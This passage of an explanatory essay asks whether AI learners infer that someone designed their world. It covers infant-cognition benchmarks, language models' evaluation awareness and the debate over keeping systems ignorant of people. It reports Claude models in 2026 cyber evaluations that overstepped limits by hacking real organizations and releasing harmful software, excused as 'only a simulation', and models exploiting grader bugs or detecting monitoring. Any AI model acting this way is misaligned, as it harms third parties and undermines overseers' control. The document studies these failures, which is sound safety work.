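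The table shows the percentage of correct choices on four of the tasks, from figures compiled by Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows whether 11-month-olds looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in versions of the same tasks, as reported by Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*.

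| What an observer should expect | Best of three networks, 2021 | Video transformer, 2022 | Transformer, 2024 | Bayesian model, 2022 | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wants the same object even after it has moved | 48.3 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 99.7 | Yes |
| A different agent may want a different object | 50.3 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 99.2 | No |
| An agent takes an efficient path | 99.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 | Yes |
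| An agent won't fetch a key it doesn't need | 78.2 | 96.9 | 57.3 | 97.0 | No |

The 2021 networks learned that agents take efficient paths, but not that an agent wants a particular object. One scored only 26% on the first task because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place after the objects swapped positions.

The Bayesian model comes from Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, who built a concept of agents into it. The model assumes that every agent has preferences among objects and some degree of efficiency, $\beta$. In situation $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

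$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. Suppose one route costs 4 steps and another costs 6. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent is equally likely to take either. If $\beta$ is 1, it takes the shorter route about 88% of the time. The model works backwards from the agent's movements to its likely preferences and efficiency, so eight videos are enough for it to form an expectation. This is close to a mathematical version of the teleological stance. *AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark, also found that a model with planning and physics built in did better than one that learned from examples, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

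These results are weaker evidence than they seem that a learner needs a ready-made concept of agents, because the Bayesian model was also given the exact position of everything on the grid, and its designers wrote it with these tasks in mind. Learned networks have also improved since then. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) reports that a network called IRENE set new records on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks. Unlike earlier networks, IRENE could keep track of which agent preferred which object.

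A model can also score high on the benchmark without thinking like an infant. The Bayesian model does much better than the 11-month-olds, who clearly succeeded on only two of the six tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have been confused by changes in the grid's layout and may not have understood what the key was for.

One of Li and colleagues' own tasks is closer to agent detection. A shape starts moving either by itself or only when a rotating spinner hits it, and it always goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and a grey square hides how the shape starts moving. An observer who can tell agents from pushed objects should expect the self-moving shape to go to the same object as before, and the pushed shape to go to the same place. The 2024 transformer scored 41% for the self-moving shape and 54% for the pushed one, although it had been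 trained on both agents and things that spinners push.

These networks were all small and narrowly trained, so they are a poor guide to large language models but a somewhat better one to restricted systems. They suggest that a learner can watch thousands of agents without learning what distinguishes an agent from a ball. In every task the agent appears on the screen, so neither benchmark tests whether a system would infer an unseen person, as infants did when a beanbag flew over a wall, let alone infer that someone drew the grid.

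### What language models get from text

Language models seem to learn a concept of agents from text, though a patchy one. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, gave four small language models pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". The first should end with a person and the second with a cause such as a storm. The models favored the right kind of noun for both sentences in 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% by chance.

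Punzo and colleagues then looked for the connections inside each network that produce this behaviour. In one model, fewer than 2% of the connections were enough to reproduce about 85% of the effect, while the other models needed 7% to 13%. The same connections worked only partly on related tasks, so they don't detect agents in general. Still, a learner that can tell an agent, such as an inspector, from a natural cause, such as a storm, has the distinction it needs to consider whether someone made a valley.

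What a model learns of this depends on its training text. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tested two small models trained on speech addressed to children, one with ten times as much text as the other. The model with more text did better on several tasks about causes and physical events, but both had trouble working out what people believe.

A model may have a concept of agents without overusing it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed animations of two triangles to nine leading models that can process images, in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. In some clips, one triangle persuaded, mocked or deceived the other, and in others the triangles drifted at random. The models described each clip, and three other language models rated how much intention the descriptions contained, from 0 to 5. Descriptions of the social clips averaged 2.3, compared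 with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. Descriptions of the random clips averaged 0.9. So the models missed much of the intention that people see and didn't often invent it where there was none.

However, each model received a clip as a grid of 16 still pictures. When Zhang and colleagues gave four of the models the pictures in reverse order, the average scores hardly changed. If the models couldn't follow the motion, they may have attributed little purpose to the drifting triangles only because they detected little movement.

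Another of Zhang and colleagues' tests is more informative about defaults. A partition hid one block from a second viewer. When the researchers asked which blocks this viewer could see, the models answered correctly 71% of the time. But when the viewer asked them to move, for example, the largest block, they chose the right one only 12% of the time, usually picking the hidden block instead. They reached 59% when the question first made them work out what the viewer could see. The models varied a great deal, and one made no mistakes, but most failed to use something they could often work out when asked. Similarly, a language model might know that someone wrote its task, and readily say so, without this affecting how it does the task, which wouldn't be much like the human default.

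When an object's appearance, material or purpose changes, language models tend to give purpose the most weight in classifying it as the same kind of thing or a different one. But a model could classify tools by purpose without attributing a purpose to rocks.

Researchers have begun to test whether Google's Gemini models share the preference for a good fit between form and function that Liquin and Lombrozo found in people. Such tests are hard to interpret because a model may accept that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe because the claim is common in its training data, or reject it because that data includes Kelemen's papers. It would also be useful to ask a model separately whether natural things have purposes and whether someone made them, as Kelemen and DiYanni asked the London schoolchildren. No published experiment seems to do this and also compare quick answers with reasoned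 ones.

### How much the idea of a maker costs

There are apparently no experiments on whether learners that never read human text would infer a maker, only arguments. Some people expect any capable learner to reach the idea easily because it explains so much at once. If someone chose the learner's tasks, that would explain why they are solvable, why they resemble one another and why they get harder. The boldest version of this argument is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would deduce that it had a creator from the structure of its surroundings alone. One counterargument is that a learner without a concept of agents can't form the hypothesis. A middle position is that a strong reasoner would reach the idea late, as a discovery.

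In statistics, the minimum description length principle favours the theory that gives the shortest total description of the theory and the data together. Suppose that a learner with a concept of agents needs 10 bits to state that someone made its tasks, and that this saves 2 bits in describing each task. The learner recovers the 10 bits after 5 tasks. A learner that must first use 1,000 bits to define an agent needs 505 tasks to recover all 1,010. If the idea saves nothing, no number of tasks is enough. These numbers are invented, and neural networks don't explicitly count bits this way, but the example separates the two issues in the disagreement: how many bits it takes to define the concept and how many bits using it saves.

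A language model could infer a designer more easily than other artificial learners, since it already has the concept of one. It hardly needs to make the inference, because it can read that companies build language models.

A self-play program is harder to classify. To choose a move, it has to consider what a good opponent would do next, much as an infant expects an agent to take an efficient path to its goal. So it has something like a concept of agents, but one limited to opponents who move pieces within the rules. A maker chooses the rules, so to represent one, the program would have to represent the possibility of different rules, and it never plays a game in which they change. A theorem prover could encounter players and strategies in the definitions of game theory, but those definitions don't connect players with the origin of the theorems.

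A learner can be very capable without looking for explanations. A program can play chess better than any human without doing so, and improving its chess would not obviously make it start. Similarly, a protein model can predict shapes very accurately without representing why anyone wanted to know them. People who expect any capable learner to arrive easily at the idea of a designer are often thinking of a general reasoner, which looks for explanations of whatever it encounters.

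There is a good argument that learners trained by reward will model their graders, because doing so can raise their scores. For example, if a proof checker has a bug, a prover that learns to exploit it will score better. But this doesn't show that a learner would infer a designer by default, since the grader is usually a program, and a learner can know its weaknesses without knowing that somebody wrote it.

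### A world with nothing undesigned in it

A restricted system may also have nothing to compare its world with. The archaeology student mentioned earlier could compare hand axes with stones split by frost, but a self-play program has encountered only a board and rules that people designed.

Information theory gives this point an exact form. If a fraction $p$ of the things a learner meets are designed, then knowing whether a thing is designed can tell it at most

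$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about anything else. This limit is 1 bit if half of the things are designed and about 0.47 bits if a tenth are. If everything is designed, it is zero. A learner whose only aim is to predict therefore gains nothing by keeping track of whether things are designed, because the answer never varies.

The learner would have no reason to believe either that its world had a maker or that it didn't. If its builders had inclined it to infer a designer, it would be right only by luck.

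Assuming a maker could still help explain other things, such as which tasks come next, but a simpler rule often predicts them equally well. After a thousand solvable puzzles, a learner can expect the next one to be solvable without any idea of who chose them. In the earlier calculation, adding a maker to this rule takes 10 more bits and saves none.

Some artificial learners do encounter both designed and undesigned things. Language models are trained on text about both watches and mountains. Protein databases contain some proteins that people designed and many more that evolved, so a protein model might learn to tell them apart, although it wouldn't need the idea of a person to do so. Even in a designed world, random noise or programming errors could provide a contrast with what was designed.

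A strong reasoner could create its own contrast by imagining how things could have been different. In chess, for example, Black's back row mirrors White's. There are 5,040 ways to arrange the king, queen, two rooks, two bishops and two knights in a row, so two random arrangements would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching. A program that worked this out could confidently reject chance. But it would have little reason to favor a designer over a simple rule that copies one row to the other side, because the rule would produce the same match.

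The program would do better to compare whole sets of rules. It could generate thousands at random, play the games and perhaps find that nearly all of them are trivial or never end. The rules of chess would then look unusual in a way that suits someone who wants a good game. But the program would discover this slowly rather than assume it by default. It would need to know that there could be someone who wants things, and it would need a reason to try other rules when only chess earns it any reward.

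Tasks that change in response to the learner may be better evidence of a designer. In self-play, the opponent gets stronger because it is a copy of the program, so the rising difficulty needs no outside explanation. But nothing in the mathematics explains why a prover receives harder theorems whenever it succeeds, so the prover might predict better by assuming that something outside is choosing the theorems. The chooser could be a person, but a short program that selected theorems by the prover's success rate would produce the same pattern.

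## Language models that see tests where there are none

Language models already face a question much like whether their world had a maker. Companies and researchers test them constantly, often by staging a situation to see what the model does, so a model may suspect that someone arranged the conversation or computer system it is in. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's tendency or ability to judge whether it is being tested or is in deployment, where people are using it for real.

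Most of the research concerns models that correctly recognize a test, because they might behave better than usual and make the test misleading. Mistaking real use for a test can also do harm, because the model may conclude that its actions have no consequences.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions about whether the record came from a test. The record's score was the fraction of answers that were "test".

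Li and colleagues summarize each model's performance by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC converts to d′ by

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$$

which gives a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7. The models could therefore tell tests from real use about as well as the London schoolchildren could tell artifacts from natural things.

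AUROC measures how well the models distinguish tests from real conversations, but not how often they mislabel real conversations as tests. Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives some idea of that rate. Six models classified records of real coding work, and on average about half of their answers were "test". If 1% of a model's conversations were tests and it labeled all of them correctly, but also labeled half of its real conversations "test", only about 2% of its "test" labels would be correct.

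The judges also relied on how an AI system writes, which is poor evidence of whether anyone is testing it. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's work the most like real use, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for work by Google's Gemini models.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of the comparison, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers collected records of the institute's staff using an AI coding assistant, then repeated the same tasks in a simulation where another language model played the user and the computer. When shown a real record and a simulated one side by side, most models identified the simulation less often than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When shown one record at a time, they labelled real and simulated records as tests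 about equally often, so on these tasks their labels were almost no evidence of whether a record came from a test.

The models were better at detecting tests when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues point out that a model may suspect a test because the task is unusual or because the surroundings look fake. A model that is suspicious of the task itself should be just as suspicious when someone really needs that task done, so it would detect more tests but also mistake more real requests for tests.

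### Models told that they are in real use

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, asked several models whether they were in a test or talking to a real user. Even when the instructions said the model was deployed, the probability that it answered "test" ranged from 15% to 55%. With no instructions about this, the probability was similar or higher.

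Each prompt also contained a paragraph written either in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, or like an ordinary person's request. The researcher's style raised the probability of a "test" answer by 13 to 27 percentage points, which is sensible because researchers run most tests.

These answers show that models don't automatically believe what their instructions say about their situation. But the answers aren't false alarms, because the models were in an experiment and the instructions were untrue. Any staged study has this problem. Researchers can use one to measure how often models recognize a test, but they need records of real use to measure false alarms.

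Baek and colleagues also compared three pairs of models, each with one version trained to reason at length before answering and one that answers directly. The reasoning versions answered "test" more often, by 9 to 31 points. Psychologists found the opposite pattern in adults, who accepted more purposes and makers when hurried. If suspicion of tests were a quick default that reflection corrects, reasoning should have reduced it. The versions also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it makes these suspicions look more like conclusions from clues.

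The models may also answer "test" out of sycophancy, a tendency to say what the person asking seems to want to hear. Baek and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and found that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. Questions that mention evaluation could have a similar effect on the judges in EvalDetectBench, although Li and colleagues included a few questions that don't.

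### Unprompted suspicions and internal signals

Researchers can avoid suggesting to a model that it is being tested by reading what it writes while it works. In the institute's research scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 13% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17% with it. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 27% and 36%. The models were right each time, since every scenario was a test. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so these figures are lower limits on how often the models suspected one.

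A third method is to look for the suspicion inside the network. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six openly available models 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the network's activity over the pairs to get a direction that separates "real" from "test". A simple classifier then scores any new prompt by how far the activity it causes points in that direction.

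In each model, the classifier separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but it did worse than chance at several other layers. Test questions also differ from casual chats in style and subject, so the classifier may partly detect careful writing rather than a suspicion that someone is testing the model.

The internal signal is a poor predictor of whether a model will write that it suspects a test. At least 94% of each model's responses to the honesty questions contained no sign of such suspicion. The correlation between the classifier's score and whether a response contained one was below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the network's activity towards "test", three of the four models they tried this on mentioned tests clearly more often, so the signal can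 influence what a model writes.

### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

In 2026, several models mistook real systems for part of a test, with serious consequences. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing their ability to break into computers. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a made-up organization. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and the models broke into real organizations' systems.

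Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed this mainly to the misconfiguration and said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded instead that the models had misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it had been too confident in inferring their beliefs from what they said.

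In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public and got into a real company's database. It had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but usually described what it saw as part of the simulation. When outside security companies' automatic scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether the model could recognize such evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the result came from a real system.

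Another model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, spent a long time investigating whether the internet it had reached was real. It decided it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet and then broke into a real company's system. Later it noticed the company's name, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

This looks like a false alarm that the model corrected, but the correction may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each set of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of including a stop, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent.

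Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognized that it had reached a real company but mistakenly thought the company was part of the exercise, probably by arrangement with the organizers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outsiders' systems as part of its exercise but never described them as simulated. Believing that something is fake and believing that it is there on purpose are therefore separate errors.

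### Design, trust or convenience

These models may have overattributed design by assuming that whatever they came across was there for the exercise. They may instead have trusted a false instruction, or accepted a conclusion because it let them carry on with the task. Anthropic's replays help distinguish these explanations, because the researchers could change one part of a record and see what the model did next.

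| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but continued about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems it could use | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder had just appeared, and 40% if it had appeared three turns earlier |
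| Research model | Let it end the task without penalty if the exercise had broken down | It gave up in every replay soon after its intended target disappeared |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | It went on interacting with the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It did so in 23% of replays, mostly just reading |

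Trust in the instruction is a reasonable explanation of how the mistakes began, because a model told it has no internet access should expect an apparently real website to be fake. The instruction also weakens the comparison with Mythos 5's separate copies, which saw each result without the instruction or the model's earlier reasoning. Misplaced trust may therefore explain some of the gap between 79% and 1%.

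But trust can't explain everything, because Opus 4.7 had been told the same thing and still recognized a real company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also attacked real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate exercise at the UK institute. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access for that exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, and that its researchers were at first unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

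Overattribution of design fits how the models interpreted particular things, such as the scanners that Mythos 5 took for actors. This tendency may come from training. Anthropic points out that many training environments are simulations, so an unsure model may lean towards thinking it is in one. That guess is usually right in those environments.

Enough evidence should still overturn even a strong expectation. Suppose a model begins with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, and each independent sign of reality doubles the odds that they are real. After seven signs, the surroundings are more likely real than simulated. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It could have kept its belief by supposing that the simulation was perfect, so that no sign would count against it, but a perfect copy of the internet is much less likely to begin with than an ordinary simulation.

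The replays are also hard to explain by saying that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. When the evidence that the target was real became stronger, the model more often wrote that it might be real, but its behaviour hardly changed. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% and carried on. As with the snapping branch in the forest, even a 1% chance is reason enough to stop when acting on a real target would do far more harm than stopping unnecessarily.

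Motivated reasoning better explains why Mythos 5 treated its situation as a simulation, because the model had a task to finish and this idea allowed it to continue. Shortly after deciding on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. As it saw more evidence later in the run that the internet was real, that share fell to almost zero before partly recovering. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private.

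The institute's own investigation supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every replay, even with 16 additions. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

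Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for clearly invalid arguments about whether the target was real. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the person was an AI agent because their project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. A general tendency to see design could also produce one-sided mistakes, but it wouldn't explain why the model attacked after saying that the person was real.

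Giving the research model permission to quit removed its reason to believe it was in a simulation, and it quit. But the new instructions also told it what to do when an exercise broke down, so it may have followed them without interpreting the evidence differently. A training experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. In later tests, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

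Convenience therefore best explains why Mythos 5 persisted, while the instructions and its experience of simulations made "it's only a simulation" the easiest excuse. There is also some evidence of a milder tendency to see tests even when a model gains nothing by it. The judges in EvalDetectBench had no task to finish, yet half of their answers about real work were "test". Convenience can't explain those answers, though the question itself may have suggested the idea of a test.

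### What the models had already read

All of these models were trained on text about AI testing, including benchmarks, staged scenarios and arguments about whether models behave differently when someone is watching. In the incidents, they also received instructions that described their situation as an exercise. They therefore already had the idea that someone might have arranged their surroundings, and only had to determine whether it applied.

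Heidari and colleagues studied when this knowledge appears, using two models whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. Both models already represented tests and real chats differently after learning to predict text, before anyone trained them to act as assistants, and later training made the difference clearer. Text alone can therefore teach a model to separate the two, although the model might only need to learn how test questions and chats usually read.

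A language model that wrongly suspects a test is something like a customer who suspects a hidden camera because a shop assistant is behaving oddly. The customer may be too quick to suspect one after watching hidden-camera programmes, but got the idea from those programmes, much as a language model can get the idea of a test from what it has read. Language models' false alarms are therefore no direct evidence about a restricted system that has never read about tests or people.

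## What follows for keeping a system ignorant of its makers

Some researchers would like to see more AI systems that have never learned about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the case for avoiding human models, meaning roughly anything a system learns about how people judge, choose or think. A system without such models could still suspect that it had a maker, because it could suppose that someone chose its tasks even if it knew nothing about who did.

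### Why leave people out

Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system knows a lot about what people find convincing, it may produce a design that looks good but isn't. If it knows only about transport, a design that looks good is more likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a worse measure of what students know if they studied past papers instead of the subject.

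An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 20% of a system's designs are good and inspectors approve all of them. If the inspectors also approve 10% of the bad designs, about 71% of approved designs are good. If the system has learned what inspectors like, and they approve 60% of its bad designs, only about 29% of approved designs are good.

Leaving people out of the training data doesn't fully remove this problem. If inspectors reject a design and engineers adjust the system until its designs pass, they may select a system that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people step in, not throughout training.

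They also worry about mistakes in building the system. If a programmer accidentally reverses the system's goal, so that it minimizes what it should maximize, the result is probably worse when the goal was human welfare than when it was solving puzzles. A faulty system that understands psychology can also hide its activities better and manipulate the people watching it.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which Garrabrant gave a reason he had come to think was stronger. Engineers might one day be able to look inside a system and check that it is thinking about physics and not about people. It would be much harder to check that a system that constantly thinks about people isn't planning to manipulate them.

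### What oversight teaches

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who took the other side in that conversation, argued that people can't supervise how a system reasons without teaching it about themselves. A physics program rewarded only for correct predictions may learn little about people, but if they also grade its reasoning, it has to learn what kind of reasoning they approve of. Shah guessed that this might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up. It would make almost no difference in a sales or marketing system, which has to model people anyway.

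So developers who want a system without human models have to give up much of their oversight, and Shah thought oversight could do more for safety than ignorance. He guessed that a plan relying on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant accepted that there was a drawback. A system that doesn't learn reasoning from people has to develop its own through a long search, rather like evolution, and may end up thinking in ways people can't follow. He saw these as two different kinds of risk and wanted researchers to study both.

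Shah also doubted that ignorance would keep protecting people as systems improved. A system has to understand people to pretend to cooperate and then turn on them, so a moderately superhuman physics system that knew nothing about people would be fairly safe. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might explore its surroundings for more resources and learn about people very quickly.

A listener raised the concern that a system that reasons about agents in general might attack whoever was running its computer without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents is already dangerous, though less so than reasoning about people, and Shah thought that anyone following this plan should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. That would rule out much more than text about people, because even a self-play chess program has to anticipate its opponent.

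### Three positions on ignorance

There are at least three positions on whether developers should try to keep a system ignorant of its makers. Each comes with a different prediction about what happens when developers remove evidence about people from the system's training.

| Position | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance fails, because the idea of a maker is a default | The system goes on treating its tasks as someone's work about as often as before | The tendency shrinks as the evidence does |
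| Ignorance holds while the ingredients of the default are absent | The tendency disappears, and comes back when developers restore the ingredients | A system without the ingredients infers a maker anyway |
| Ignorance is the wrong aim, because a system that guesses at a maker will fill in wrong purposes | The system still sometimes guesses, gets the purposes wrong and behaves worse as a result | Its wrong guesses make no difference, or it never guesses |

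The human tendency to overattribute purpose probably comes from things like having a concept of agents and growing up among made objects. Everyone psychologists have tested had most of these influences, so we can't tell from their results what a learner without them would do. There is therefore little direct evidence that trying to keep a restricted system ignorant of its makers would fail, though it may well fail with language models.

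Whether ignorance is the wrong aim depends partly on whether a learner would infer a maker by default. A system that never thinks of a maker can't be wrong about what the maker wants. The danger is greatest if a system easily arrives at the idea of a maker but lacks accurate information about that maker.

### What happens to knowledge left out of training

In published work, no one seems to have removed every trace of people from a system's training and then checked whether it had the idea of a maker. But researchers have removed other subjects from language models' training text.

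O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter took out about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. On a test that asked the models to judge each answer on its own, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. But when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could understand and use it.

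O'Brien and colleagues also found that the missing subject was hard to teach the model, even with 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), arguing that a model can lack information and still learn it quickly.

In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a smaller model caught up much faster. It had about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its training text had contained little medicine. After training on about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly one for every 200,000 tokens in its original training, it could predict such articles as well as a model that had trained on everything. Predicting the wording of an article is easier than answering questions about medicine, which may explain some of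 the difference from O'Brien and colleagues' result. Still, a system could stay ignorant throughout training and then learn what had been left out soon after seeing the relevant text.

Small leaks during training may matter too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. They therefore removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model then predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. They warn that more capable models might learn a subject from the little that slips through.

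A simple classifier could use the internal activity of Rathi and Radford's filtered models to tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. But it had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A system that had never read about people might likewise register a trace of them as unfamiliar without being able to infer anything about them.

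A system might also piece together what its developers removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes language models that made similar inferences, including one that worked out that an unnamed city was Paris from hints scattered across its training documents. The paper also reports that such inferences are unreliable, especially in smaller models. The model that identified Paris presumably already knew about the city, so it only had to match the hints to it. A system with no concept of a person would have to form that concept first.

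The idea of a maker would be harder to filter out than a medical fact. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a list of keywords can remove a particular fact or event, but removing an abstract concept takes a more sophisticated filter. Tasks also carry traces of the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant say that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options for each question on a biology test scored 46%. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training systems in computer-generated worlds, which should contain fewer such traces, although a person still has to write the program that generates them.

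These experiments support the view that what a system knows depends on what its developers leave in the training data. But they can't show whether the idea of a maker is a default, because they concern knowledge, such as medicine, that nobody thinks language models have by default. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, filtering could remove knowledge of who built a system and when, but might leave in place a general tendency to treat any orderly thing as someone's work.

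### Is it better to tell the system?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether informing a system is better than keeping it ignorant. The researchers trained four language models that differed in what they had read about AI. They addressed each model as an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

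The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described situations like those in the article questions but not like those in the textbook questions, so the good effect wasn't limited to situations the model had read about. Most of the effect survived further training as an assistant.

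Those who think ignorance is the wrong aim can point to the gap between the filtered model's 31% and the 9% of the model trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse because its training data contained hardly anything about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, so it hadn't learned what to consider. But it still did better than the model trained on ordinary text, which includes what people usually write about AI.

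The experiment also doesn't quite test knowledge of makers, because the added documents showed AI systems behaving well and didn't give the model accurate information about who had built it or why. All four models were trained on a lot of text about people. They were also fairly weak and chose between only two options, so their choices may be a poor guide to what a capable system would do.

It also isn't obvious that a wrong guess about a maker's purposes would do harm. A theorem prover might exploit a bug in its proof checker because it has concluded that its maker wants accepted proofs, true or not, but it can also learn to do this for the reward alone. The wrong guess matters only if it leads the system to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, such as applying the same idea of what its maker wants to a new kind of task.

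Training may also give a system some evidence of its maker's purposes. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that language models can infer what behaviour their training is teaching them. But their developers may have wanted something else, as with the faulty proof checker, so a system that relied on this evidence alone could be confidently wrong about their aims.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when someone is monitoring it. A developer could filter out those accounts and still tell the model who made it and why.

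### Which beliefs would change what a system does

A system could believe that its tasks are for something, that someone made them, or that particular people made them for particular ends. Each of these beliefs would affect its behaviour differently.

A system that thinks its tasks have a purpose might look for an intended solution. It might search longer before giving up on a puzzle, or assume that every piece it was given is useful. This would help with puzzles people wrote but waste time on problems nobody designed. Such behaviour doesn't always require that belief, though. A system can learn to pick the longest answer because long answers are often right, without any idea that someone wrote the test.

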